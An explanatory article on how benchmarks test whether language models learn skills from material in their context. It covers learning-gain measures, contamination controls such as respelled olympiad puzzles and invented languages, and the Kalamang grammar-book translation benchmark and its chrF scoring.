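# Benchmarks of skill learning from long contexts and instructions

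## What does it mean for a model to learn a skill from its context?

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the computation again. Benchmarks of skill learning from context put teaching material in the passage, such as a grammar book or the rules of a made-up game. They then test whether the model, with no retraining, can do something it could not do without the material.

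### Weights and context

The probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, the numbers that training sets. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, has 175 billion of them. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage, an algorithm runs the model over a huge collection of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next *token*, which is a whole word or a fragment of one. GPT-3's pretraining used 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Developers can later change the weights again through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a narrower set of examples.

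The *context* is all the text available to the model when it is used: instructions, documents, the question, and any part of the answer it has already written. The *context window* is the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares the window to a "working memory", separate from the large body of text used to train the model.

A prompt can change what a model does because the output depends on both:

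P(next token) = f(context; weights)

*In-context learning* means doing better at a task because of material in the context, with the model's weights unchanged. Changing the context changes a model's output probabilities, but pretraining surprisingly also produces models in which solved examples early in the context improve later answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, showed this with a toy task in which the model had to remove random symbols from a word. Accuracy rose with more solved examples in the prompt, adding a plain description of the task raised it further, and the largest models gained most from each extra example. The improvement lasts only while the material stays in the context, so it is absent from a new conversation without that material.

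### From a handful of examples to whole books

Before GPT-3, researchers usually got a language model to do a new task by fine-tuning it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues tested how well a model could do without fine-tuning. They called a prompt *zero-shot* if it held only an instruction, *one-shot* if it added one solved example, and *few-shot* if it held as many solved examples as would fit in the context window. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, which usually fit 10 to 100 examples.

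Some of the tasks look like learning in the ordinary sense. When GPT-3 was told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, it wrote a sentence in which people "screeghed at each other for several minutes". The phrasing is awkward, but the model inflected the made-up verb and used it in a scene where it more or less makes sense. Brown and colleagues left open whether examples teach the model a new task or help it recognise one from pretraining, and suspected the answer varies from task to task.

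GPT-3's window of about two thousand tokens holds a few pages. In May 2023 the AI company Anthropic enlarged the window of its model Claude from 9,000 tokens to 100,000, which Anthropic's *100k context windows* equates with about 75,000 words, enough for a novel. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation page for its flagship model of autumn 2026, gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens. The input can take up 922,000 of them, which is 450 times GPT-3's whole window. A complete reference grammar now fits easily in a prompt, as do thousands of solved examples.

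A model can't necessarily use everything that fits in its context window. Anthropic's *Context windows* warns developers that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, an effect it calls "context rot". Anthropic's announcement *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* acknowledges that a million-token window matters only if the model can recall the right details and reason across them.

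### Finding, applying, inferring

To demonstrate its model's 100,000-token context window, Anthropic put all of *The Great Gatsby* in a prompt and changed one line to say that Mr. Carraway was a software engineer at Anthropic. When asked what was different, the model answered correctly. This tests *retrieval*, the ability to find information in the text. In the standard version, the "needle in a haystack" test, the model must find one statement hidden in a long stretch of irrelevant text. A model can pass either test by locating a fact, without learning to do anything new.

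A low score on a hard retrieval task is evidence about how well a model searches, rather than whether it can learn a skill. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) describes retrieval tasks that are algorithmically trivial but still hard for the strongest models, partly because of how the distracting text is arranged and partly because there are more candidates to search through. *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (2024) argued that tasks needing only a little, easily located information are the least informative about what a model can do with a long text.

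A *deductive* task gives the model a rule to apply. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a team from Tencent and Fudan University, include many such tasks in their benchmark CL-bench. In one kind, the context sets out the legal system of a fictional country, including precedents, and the model has to decide a case. The context doesn't contain the verdict, so the model has to work it out by applying the law to the case.

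In an *inductive* task, the model must work out a rule from data or examples. One CL-bench context, for instance, consists of experimental data on electrons spiralling through a magnetic field. The "Rosetta Stone" puzzles of the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students, are a cleaner example. Each puzzle gives some sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, then asks for translations of other sentences. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) studies 53 of these puzzles, which have 16 examples on average, though one has only six. *Think Fast* (2026) reports estimates by four medallists from the international olympiad that a problem sheet takes people 8 minutes at the easiest level and 75 at the hardest.

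Only deduction and induction are candidates for skill learning, because only in these does the material supply a method for handling cases or evidence for one. *CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of contexts that mix text and images, distinguishes between locating evidence, applying new information and learning new rules. One of its tasks gives the model a company's financial report and asks for the return on equity, which is the product of profit margin, asset turnover and a leverage ratio. The formula is standard, so the model needs only the numbers from the report and doesn't have to learn a skill from it. The task can still look like more than retrieval, because the report is new to the model and the answer takes some arithmetic.

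Of the six models that Wei and colleagues tested, one led both on locating evidence and on learning new rules, while another led on applying new information. This suggests that strength in one of these abilities does not guarantee strength in another, though the evidence is weak because it covers only six models and each ability was tested on different tasks. A model also has to find a rule before it can apply it, so a wrong answer on a deductive task may come from failing to retrieve the rule or from failing to apply it, and the score is the same in either case.

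### Why the test needs new cases

Suppose a grammar gives a suffix for forming plurals and lists the plurals of five nouns. A question about one of those five tests only retrieval. To test whether the model can use the rule, the examiner has to ask about a noun that isn't on the list. This is why the questions in Rosetta Stone puzzles use sentences that do not appear in the examples.

However, some new cases are so similar to something in the material that copying works. Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, checked for this by deleting from long prompts either the tenth of the examples most similar to the test question or the tenth least similar. On classification tasks, such as labelling what a bank's customer wants, losing the similar examples did markedly more harm. On mathematics and summarisation, it made little difference which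 tenth was deleted. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) likewise attributes most of the benefit of very long prompts to having more relevant examples to retrieve, rather than to learning the boundaries between categories better. A model can label an unseen message correctly by finding the most similar example and repeating its label. Whether that counts as a skill is debatable, but it is certainly a lesser one than working out what the categories mean.

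### The teaching material

Benchmark builders have used four kinds of material.

- Reference books describe a whole subject in prose and examples, like the grammar of Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, that *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tests as a source for translation.
- Large collections of solved examples, hundreds or thousands to a prompt, show a task being done over and over, usually with little or no explanation.
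- Stated rules set out a system that the model has not met, such as a new game or an invented programming language.
- Unexplained puzzles give a few examples that obey a rule and leave the solver to discover it.

### The learning gain

A model that scores well on a task after reading about it may already have had the skill. Chollet (2019) made a more general version of this point in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, before GPT-3 existed. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and we can infer that they are able to learn. We can't infer the same about a machine, because its builders can give it any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Chollet concluded that tests should measure how efficiently a system acquires skills, and he built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles, to measure this.

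A language model may already have learned a skill in pretraining rather than from its context. Most of the olympiad puzzles concern obscure or extinct languages, but *Think Fast* points out that some concern well-known ones such as Italian, which a model can translate from memory. It could get full marks on the Italian puzzle while ignoring every example in it.

The simplest correction is to run the test twice with the same model and the same questions, once with the teaching material and once without. The second run gives the *no-material baseline*. Write S for the score; the *learning gain* is then

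G = S(with material) − S(without material)

Ten points are harder to come by for a model that starts at 85 than for one that starts at 20, or so one might think. The *normalised gain* therefore divides by the room for improvement, where S_max is the highest possible score:

g = G / (S_max − S(without material))

In a hypothetical example, two models take a translation test scored out of 100, once with a grammar of the language in the prompt and once without. Model A saw a lot of text in the language during pretraining, and Model B saw none.

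| Invented scores | Without grammar | With grammar | Gain G | Normalised gain g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 | 90 | 8 | 8/18 = 0.44 |
| Model B | 10 | 60 | 50 | 50/90 = 0.56 |

Model A has by far the highest final score, at 90 points, but it already scored 82 before seeing the grammar. The grammar raised Model B's score by six times as many points as Model A's. Final scores are useful for choosing a model to translate with, but the gain is the better measure of how much each model learned from the grammar.

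The normalised gain comes from physics teaching. Hake (2001), in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, used it to compare 62 introductory courses, with 6,542 students in total, whose classes started from very different levels. A class that rises from 44% to 63% gains 19 of a possible 56 points, a normalised gain of 0.34. Traditional lecture courses averaged 0.23, and courses built around discussion and hands-on activity averaged 0.48. Hake argued for using the normalised gain because it had no significant correlation with the starting score in his data, whereas the raw gain did.

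*A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d* (2016), however, finds that the measure favours groups with higher starting scores, because it assumes that they have a harder time improving. In the invented table, Model A's 8-point rise gives it 0.44, but the same rise from 10 to 18 would have given Model B only 0.09. If Model A's last mistakes happened to be easy to fix, 0.44 overstates how well it learned.

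The normalised gain is unreliable when the first score is close to the maximum. A model that falls from 98 to 95 gets a normalised gain of −1.5, and the gain is undefined for a model that starts with a perfect score, because the denominator is zero. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), a study of physics students, reports the same problem for individual high scorers and treats the normalised gain as one piece of data among several. That seems right for models too, so reports should give both raw scores and include the normalised gain only as a supplement.

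These complications mostly disappear when a model can solve almost none of the tasks without the context. When Dou and colleagues removed the contexts from CL-bench, the model they tested solved under 1% of the tasks. With a baseline that low, the score with the context is nearly equal to the gain from it, which is a good reason to build tests from unfamiliar material.

Gains also depend on how the benchmark computes S. *From Context to Skills* (2026) sets out the strict rule behind CL-bench-style scoring. Each task j comes with several yes-or-no criteria, and the task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of them:

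y_j = r_j1 × r_j2 × … × r_jK

Each r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so one failure brings the product to zero. S is the share of tasks with y_j = 1. In another invented case, each task has ten criteria, and the model passes each criterion independently 60% of the time without the material and 95% of the time with it. The share of criteria passed rises by 35 points, but the share of tasks solved rises by 59 points for the same answers, from 0.6% (0.6 to the tenth power) to about 60% (0.95 to the tenth). The normalised gain is 0.88 when counted by criteria and only 0.60 when counted by solved tasks. Comparing gains across benchmarks with different scoring rules is therefore close to meaningless.

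A gain in score also doesn't show what the material contributed. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction and 71.2% with solved examples in the prompt. The examples were other quiz questions, so they are unlikely to have taught GPT-3 the facts it was missing. More likely, they showed it what kind of answer was expected, in which case it gained seven points without learning a new skill.

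Removing material piece by piece gives more detailed evidence than removing all of it. Majmudar and Filatova deleted single examples from their olympiad puzzles. Each deleted example contained a word that appeared in no other example and was needed for at least one question. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one sentence contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions depend on it. Three leading models often still answered correctly after such deletions, although they were told to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. They may have inferred some of those answers from the remaining examples, since a model can sometimes rebuild a missing word from parts that recur elsewhere. Other answers may come from pretraining.

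## How can a test rule out that the model already had the skill?

A model can solve a linguistics olympiad puzzle without learning anything from it. The puzzle and its answers may have been in the pretraining data, or the model may already know the language. Both are forms of *contamination*, the presence in the training data of the test questions or of the skill being tested. Ruling out one doesn't rule out the other. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Welsh, which OpenAI's GPT-5 can already translate into English. A new Welsh puzzle would have no leaked answers but would still be trivial for GPT-5.

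Subtracting the no-material baseline only partly controls for prior skill. A model that picked up some of a language in pretraining may fail without example sentences and succeed with them because the examples help it recall words it has already seen, and this gain looks just like learning. Using material that is entirely new to the model is safer. Benchmark builders have found several ways to get such material, but none fully excludes prior knowledge.

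### Rare languages

The simplest way is to test on something real that few people have written about, like the Kalamang language. *Linguini* (2024) takes its problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad because, in most cases, the problem is a model's only information about the language. LingOly (2024) draws on the United Kingdom competition. It has 1,133 questions from 90 puzzles, at five levels of difficulty from "Breakthrough" to "Round 2", according to *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025). The LingOly paper concluded that, once memorisation was accounted for, multi-step reasoning in unfamiliar domains still challenged the models of the time.

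Memorisation is hard to rule out. Khouja and colleagues tested for it by deleting the example sentences from the UK puzzles, which should have made the questions unanswerable. GPT-4o still got 8% right, and Llama 3.3 70B got 5%. Some of this was guesswork, since many answers are a single digit or letter. But GPT-4o also got 7% of the hard-to-guess answers right, and once correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh as *Aeth meddyg i Gymru*. As training collections grow, they also include more text in rare languages.

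### Altered versions of familiar things

Another approach is to use a *counterfactual task*, which keeps a procedure the model knows but changes an assumption behind it. For example, 15 + 6 is 21 in ordinary arithmetic, but in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, it is 22. Someone who has only memorised base-10 sums can't do the second sum, which requires understanding how to carry.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested GPT-4, Claude and Google's PaLM-2 on the usual and altered versions of 11 tasks, and checked whether the models understood the changed assumption. They mostly did better than chance on the altered versions, but substantially worse than on the usual ones, even where they passed the check. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) takes this as a sign that models often rely on narrow procedures that don't transfer easily.

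That seems a fair reading of the gap, but the gap doesn't measure inability to learn, because old habits can also get in the way, as they would for a touch typist on a keyboard with two keys swapped. The altered version may not be new to the model either, since plenty of text about base 9 exists. The models are now three years old, so the size of the gap is mostly of historical interest.

LingOly-TOO applies the same idea to 82 of the UK puzzles. Khouja and colleagues replaced each language's name with "Language X", cut cultural details that could identify it, and then respelled the language by exchanging its letters. Experts wrote separate rules for each puzzle, because a random scramble could make it unsolvable. Turkish, for instance, has a suffix meaning "lacking" that takes the form *-siz*, *-suz*, *-süz* or *-sız* depending on the vowel before it. The rule depends on pairs of similar-sounding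 vowels, such as *e* with *i* and *o* with *u*, so a respelling can exchange one pair for another but can't break up a pair. Useful loanwords stay unchanged, because many contestants had solved a puzzle on the language Taa by guessing that *bòkòsè* meant "box".

In the Somali puzzle, solvers have to discover that a verb adds *-ay* in the first person and *-tay* in the third, and that the *t* becomes *d* after the guttural consonants *q*, *c*, *x* and the apostrophe. (A few other consonants cause changes of their own.) The respelling rules keep *t* and *d* fixed. The four gutturals can trade places with one another, and so can *l*, *r*, *w* and *y*, the eight other consonants, and the five vowels. Here is what one permitted respelling would do to two Somali verbs, *keen* ("bring") and *bax* ("leave"):

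| | Original | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| *keen*, first person | keenay | niisel |
| *keen*, third person | keentay | niistel |
| *bax*, first person | baxay | feqel |
| *bax*, third person | baxday | feqdel |

Knowing Somali doesn't help with *feqdel*. But the endings are still regular, now *-el* and *-tel*, and *t* still becomes *d* after a guttural, so the solver has to reason the same way as before. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample of the respelled puzzles and confirmed that the original steps still solved them.

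The best models answered about 59% of the original questions correctly. On the respelled versions, the top score was GPT-5's 48%, with 81% on the easiest puzzles and about 31% on the hardest. Scores fell most on widely spoken languages, by 59 points on the Japanese and Finnish puzzles and by 57 on the Italian one. Without the example sentences, GPT-4o scored only 2% and Llama 3% on respelled questions, so the respelling blocked most answers from memory.

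### What the drop measures

The 11-point drop may not measure how much prior knowledge had inflated the scores, because it could have other causes. Khouja and colleagues tested some of them.

Another possible explanation for the drop in scores after respelling is that the models had memorised the original puzzles and their answers, rather than knowing the languages. The team therefore tested the models on five puzzles from the 2025 competition before they were published online. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score still fell from 25% to 20% after respelling, and GPT-4o's from 16% to 9%, so leaked answers can't explain these drops.

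Strange spelling might also make a puzzle harder for anyone, so the team gave six easy puzzles to 172 people who spoke only English, half with the original spelling and half with a respelled version. Neither group knew the languages, but people averaged 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the respelled version. The result is shaky because random guessing would have scored 9% and the difference is only borderline significant. Still, models trained to reason at length before answering lost 5.8 points on the same puzzles, about as much as people did. If strange spelling lowers models' scores that much on every puzzle, it could account for half of their overall drop, but not for the 59-point drop on Japanese, where knowing the language must have mattered a great deal.

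A third possibility is that the tokenizer splits unusual spellings into unhelpful tokens. Making Aya 23, a multilingual model, read the words letter by letter did not improve its scores. But Aya scored under 9% in every version of the experiment, so this experiment is a poor test of what holds back stronger models.

Khouja and colleagues also scored each question by the worst result on any of its versions, which lowered GPT-5's score to 29%. A solver who had found the rule should do about equally well on every respelling. But some of that drop is automatic because the worst of several noisy results is lower than their average.

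### Invented languages

A model can't have already read text in a language invented for the test. It may have read text in older invented languages, as *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found when it tested 12 models on 21 existing constructed languages, including Esperanto, Klingon and Tolkien's Quenya.

Sixteen of these languages take their vocabulary from natural ones. Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights begins *Tote le esseres human* in Interlingua, which many Europeans could understand without a lesson. The other five use made-up words. In Kotava, the same sentence begins *Kot ayik sokoblir*. Jeong and colleagues scored translations with chrF++, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many character sequences, words and word pairs a translation shares with a reference translation. When translating into English, the ten open-weight models (whose weights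 anyone can download) averaged 35.2 for languages with borrowed vocabulary and 14.5 for those with made-up vocabulary. When translating from English, they averaged 21.3 and 9.2, respectively.

Part of the gap may come from the metric, since copying an Interlingua sentence unchanged earns some points for its resemblance to English. But the models also did badly on Volapük, a nineteenth-century language whose inventor borrowed words and heavily distorted them. This distortion resembles Khouja and colleagues' respelling and seems to have had a similar effect.

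To estimate how much of each language a model had been trained on, Jeong and colleagues took up to 10,000 eight-token sequences from texts in that language. They counted how often these sequences occurred in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is searchable. For languages with borrowed vocabulary, translation scores were higher when exposure was greater, with correlations of 0.734 and 0.558 for the two translation directions. For made-up vocabularies, scores varied little with exposure, though five languages are too few to establish this.

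The team then put a short word list in the prompt, with the closest dictionary entry for each word of the sentence. The list raised the English translation scores of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, by 9.8 points for made-up vocabularies and 5.1 for borrowed ones. OLMo 2's scores rose by 8.2 and 6.2 points. The list therefore helped both models more with made-up vocabularies, where they scored worst.

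Newly invented material avoids the exposure problem, and researchers can check this by testing models without the contexts, as Dou and colleagues did for CL-bench. *SynthWorlds* pairs documents about the real world with documents about an invented one. Both collections are connected in the same way, but knowledge of the real world is useless in the invented one. If a model does better in the real world, stored knowledge is the likely reason, because the reasoning is equally complex in both.

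### Fresh cases and secret ones

A program can generate new cases faster than old ones leak. LingOly-TOO's software moves every letter within a group by arranging the group in a random ring and replacing each letter with the next. A group of n letters has (n − 1)! such rings, so the four groups in the Somali puzzle allow

3! × 3! × 7! × 4! = 4,354,560

respellings. Other benchmarks generate whole formal grammars at random.

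The puzzles a program generates are all of one type, however many there are, and a model can become familiar with that type. Khouja and colleagues make a related criticism of mathematics tests that only change the numbers in a word problem, because the new questions remain close to ones the model may have seen. A developer could also use the same program to produce training material, and the model would then be familiar with the type of puzzle even though each test puzzle was new.

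Keeping test questions secret prevents a model from having seen those exact questions in training. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) used the five previously unpublished problems from the individual contest of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. Outside teams submitted models that ran on a machine with no network connection. Only the olympiad officials who uploaded the problems had access to them, so the other organisers never saw them.

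Teams can learn about a test from their scores, even when the questions reveal nothing. The teams made 731 submissions, up to ten a day per team, and could have kept any changes that happened to raise their scores. The organisers therefore showed them results on eight of the fourteen tasks and withheld the rest until the end.

Sánchez and colleagues also tested 15 existing models without the competition's limits on computing power. Members of the olympiad's jury gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a score worth a gold medal. Although the questions were secret, the models may have known something about the languages, which included Central Alaskan Yup'ik. Sánchez and colleagues found that such knowledge gave no significant help, but a test with only five problems could easily miss a modest benefit. The gold-medal score is still better evidence that a model can work out an unfamiliar language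 than a high score on old puzzles would be. It also suggests that LingOly-TOO's 48%, which came from 2025 models, no longer reflects how well the best systems perform.

A secret test can be used only once or a few times. Olympiad contestants usually practise on past problems, and once these are online they can end up in training data. LingOly-TOO's licence forbids training on the benchmark or reposting it as plain text, but people may not comply, and the original puzzles and solutions are already on the UK competition's website.

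Publishing a benchmark can expose later models to the skill itself, as well as to the test questions. ConlangBench includes more than 21 million sentence pairs for training. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on some of these pairs, and its score for translating Klingon into English rose from 9.7 to 55.4. Training separate versions for eight languages took about seven hours on one graphics processor. Any developer could do the same, so whether Klingon counts as unfamiliar depends on the model and when it was trained. A high score is weaker evidence of learning if the model was trained after the benchmark was published.

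### New content, old abilities

Even a secret, newly invented language is partly familiar to a model. Respelled Turkish still has Turkish grammar, and a model trained on text about vowel patterns like the one in *-siz* may recognise them in any spelling.

Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, found signs of this with made-up grammars. They had models rework 45 English sentences to fit each of nine sets of grammatical features, one step at a time, with each prompt stating the feature to apply. Rearranging a sentence into object–verb–subject order is in principle no harder than rearranging it into subject–object–verb order, but far fewer human languages use it. The models generally handled common patterns better than rare ones. Familiarity probably explains some of the difference, because the prompts stated the rules for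 both, but it may not explain all of it, because some of the rare grammars were also more complicated.

A test can guarantee that its words, facts or rules are new to the model, but the model still works on them with abilities from pretraining, such as reading instructions, spotting a suffix or applying a pattern to another word. Without those abilities, it couldn't use a grammar given in its context. Contestants in a linguistics olympiad can also read and reason before they see a puzzle about Somali verbs, and we still say that they learned something about those verbs from the puzzle. A gain on new content is good evidence that the model got that content from its context, but it doesn't show that the context gave the model a new ability to learn.

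## Can a model learn to translate a language from one grammar book?

In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), a benchmark based on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. A model reads a grammar of Kalamang in its context and then translates sentences between Kalamang and English. Models do far better with the grammar than without it, but the quality of their translations is harder to judge because the test is small and the usual score can be high even when a translation reverses the meaning.

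### The book and the test

There were other reasons to choose Kalamang besides its rarity. It has no close relative with many speakers, so a model can't rely on knowledge of a similar language, as Ruder explains in *True Zero-shot MT*, a newsletter article on language technology. It is also written in the Latin alphabet, which makes it easy to process, and the Kalamang community agreed to the use of its data.

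MTOB supplies three resources:

- The linguist Eline Visser's reference grammar is about 500 pages long and contains explanations as well as more than 1,000 example sentences with translations.
- A word list pairs Kalamang words with English ones. The copy used by Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar*, has 3,813 entries.
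- A small collection of parallel sentences gives further translated examples. Aycock and colleagues count 400 pairs, and *Cartridges* (2025) counts 375.

The original test has 50 sentences in each direction. When translating into English, the model has to understand Kalamang but writes in a language it knows well. When translating into Kalamang, it has to find the right words and put the right endings on them.

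One of Visser's examples begins *bal se sor-at na*, "the dog ate the fish". Word by word, this is "dog", a marker meaning roughly "already", "fish" with the ending *-at*, and "consume". A translator can look up "dog", "fish" and "consume" in the word list, but also needs to know that *-at* marks the object, or to have seen similar sentences, to tell which animal ate the other.

The benchmark's creators prepared shorter versions of the book for models that couldn't fit all of it. *Cartridges* describes a version of about 50,000 tokens, which contains an overview chapter, a table of word parts and the word list, and another of about 100,000 tokens, which contains the chapters most useful for translation. Developers often report scores for a "half book" and a "full book" instead. In *MiniMax-01* (2025), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, these are about 81,000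 and 133,000 tokens. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states which version the model read.

### How chrF scores a translation

Most MTOB scores use chrF, which works like chrF++ but counts only the character sequences that a translation and its reference share, not the words or word pairs. For each length n from 1 to 6, the software lists every run of n characters in both sentences, ignoring spaces. Precision is the share of the translation's runs that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the translation. Averaging each over the six lengths gives P and R, which combine into

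chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

β is normally 2, which makes recall count for more than precision.

Suppose the reference is "the dog ate the fish" and a model writes "the fish ate the dog". Without spaces, both sentences have 16 letters.

| Length n | Runs in each sentence | Runs shared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 15 | 14 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 14 | 12 | 0.86 |
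| 4 | 13 | 10 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 12 | 7 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 11 | 4 | 0.36 |

The sentences are equally long, so P and R are both 0.751 and chrF is 75.1. That is a very high score, even though the translation wrongly has the fish eating the dog. "A dog has eaten a fish", which is nearly right, scores only 26.0 because few of its longer runs of characters match the reference.

Aycock and colleagues criticise MTOB for using chrF, which they say ignores word order, and use chrF++ instead. But chrF is slightly sensitive to word order, because its longer character runs cross word boundaries, and chrF++ doesn't always help. In the example, all five words and three of the four word pairs match, so the score for the reversed sentence rises to 78.2.

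Aycock and colleagues scored 18.9 chrF++ translating into Kalamang and 18.2 into English by replacing each word with its closest dictionary match, without using any grammar. Low scores can therefore reflect a few correct words and no understanding of the sentence.

### Gemini 1.5 and the human learner

According to Ruder, the first models tested on MTOB all did worse than a human learner, and Anthropic's Claude 2 came closest. In 2024 Google launched Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose context window could fit the whole grammar. Its technical report claimed that, given the grammar, the model learns to translate English into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content", as quoted in Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation in Gemini 1.5*.

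*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) reads the same report less favourably, stating that the models failed to match the human baseline. Both descriptions could be accurate, because Google's claim covers only translation into Kalamang and the model may have done worse than the human when translating from it. "Similar" could also describe a score slightly below the human's.

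The person in the comparison was Tanzer, MTOB's first author, who began with no knowledge of Kalamang. Ruder reports that Tanzer read the grammar for more than ten hours, then spent several weeks translating the test sentences with access to the parallel sentences and the Internet. So Tanzer had help that the model lacked. Aycock and colleagues add that a person can keep learning from the test sentences while translating them.

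However, Tanzer was still a beginner, and matching a beginner is far from translating well. One learner also can't show how much learners vary. A trained linguist might have done much better with the same book, and most people would probably have done worse.

The human ratings in Google's report have a further problem. Aycock and colleagues point out that the Gemini team asked this same learner, who wasn't fluent, to rate both the model's translations and the learner's own. A rater who isn't fluent will miss some mistakes, and one who recognises their own translations can't be impartial. The claim of near-human performance is therefore weak evidence about quality, though the improvement from reading the book doesn't depend on that claim.

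### Later scores

The table shows chrF scores for translation from English into Kalamang. *MiniMax-01* gives scores for six models with no book, half the book and the whole book. The last two rows show the half-book and whole-book scores Meta published for its two Llama 4 models, which Willison dates to 5 April 2025. Meta's *Llama 4* page describes these scores as internal runs, and Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page names the metric as chrF.

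| Model | No book | Half book | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.9 | 54.3 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.2 | 53.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16.8 | 53.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.2 | 49.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen-Long | 16.6 | 48.5 | 45.9 |
| MiniMax-Text-01 | 6.0 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | – | 42.2 | 39.7 |

These models are from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what today's best models can do. But they do show a large learning gain. The six models with a no-book score scored 29 to 46 points higher with the material, a difference far too large for a small test or a forgiving metric to explain.

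MiniMax's own model had the largest gain, mainly because it started from the lowest score. The company searched its pretraining data and found very little about Kalamang, and it suspects that the other models had been trained on more. That may be true, since Visser's grammar is freely available online. But a score of 20 rather than 6 without the book could also come from a different style of guessing, because a model that doesn't know Kalamang will still match some letters if it copies names from the English sentence or guesses Indonesian-looking words.

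The differences between the better models are also hard to interpret. Suppose scores on individual sentences have a standard deviation of 20 points. The average over 50 sentences has a standard error of about 20/√50 = 2.8 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 5.5 points. Comparing models on the same sentences removes some of that noise, but a lead of two or three points is still very weak evidence that one model is better. Aycock and colleagues also describe the test sentences as short and easy, so we can't infer from a good score how a model would handle long sentences.

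Giving a model the whole book often helps no more than giving it half. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the two Gemini models scored two to four points higher with the whole book than with half, but the other four models with scores for both did slightly worse. Llama 4 Scout lost 2.5 points, even though Meta advertises a ten-million-token context window for it.

The effect on Qwen-Long was much larger in the other direction, from Kalamang into English. *MiniMax-01* measures this direction with BLEURT, which uses a trained model to estimate how people would rate a translation. Qwen-Long scored 30.1 with no book, 53.1 with half of it and only 32.2 with all of it. It could evidently use the half-length version, so the drop looks like a failure to handle the longer text. MTOB tests long-context reading as well as language learning, and its scores don't separate the two.

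It also matters what "one book" includes. Aycock and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a test set of 100 sentences made by combining the two original sets. Their scores are in chrF++:

| Material in the context | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole grammar | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Grammar and word list | 38.3 | 39.6 |
| Grammar, word list and 400 parallel sentences | 43.7 | 46.1 |

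The grammar accounts for most of the gain, but the word list and the sentences add another nine to twelve points. MiniMax also put all three resources in its prompts. Comparing Gemini 1.5 Flash's 34.4 with Gemini 1.5 Pro's 57.9 doesn't show how much better the larger model learns, because the metric, the test set and the material all differ.

In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) used software to select the most relevant material for each sentence, which was two dictionary entries per word, a few similar parallel sentences and two passages from the grammar. Given only this material, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, scored 25.6 chrF when translating into Kalamang. They then trained the model to translate only other languages from the same kind of material, rewarding translations with high chrF scores,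 and its Kalamang score rose to 34.6.

This suggests that a low MTOB score can come from a lack of practice at using reference material, which training on other languages can partly fix. But because the reward was chrF, some of the improvement may come from translations that score higher on chrF without being better. Other work, including *SIEVE* (2026) and *Cartridges++* (Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues, 2026), trains models on MTOB's own materials, which is a different test from having them read the materials in a prompt.

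### What a better test would show

Some of MTOB's weaknesses are easy to fix. A test with several hundred new sentences, some of them long, would make small differences between models meaningful. Several human learners could work with the same materials and restrictions as the model, and fluent speakers could judge the translations without knowing who or what produced them.

Human judges would be hard to find. Aycock and colleagues left out human evaluation because they considered it infeasible to recruit proficient Kalamang speakers. Judges would be valuable because they can rate meaning and grammar separately, while chrF combines both in one number. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), human evaluators found that the models conveyed meaning better than they produced grammatical sentences.

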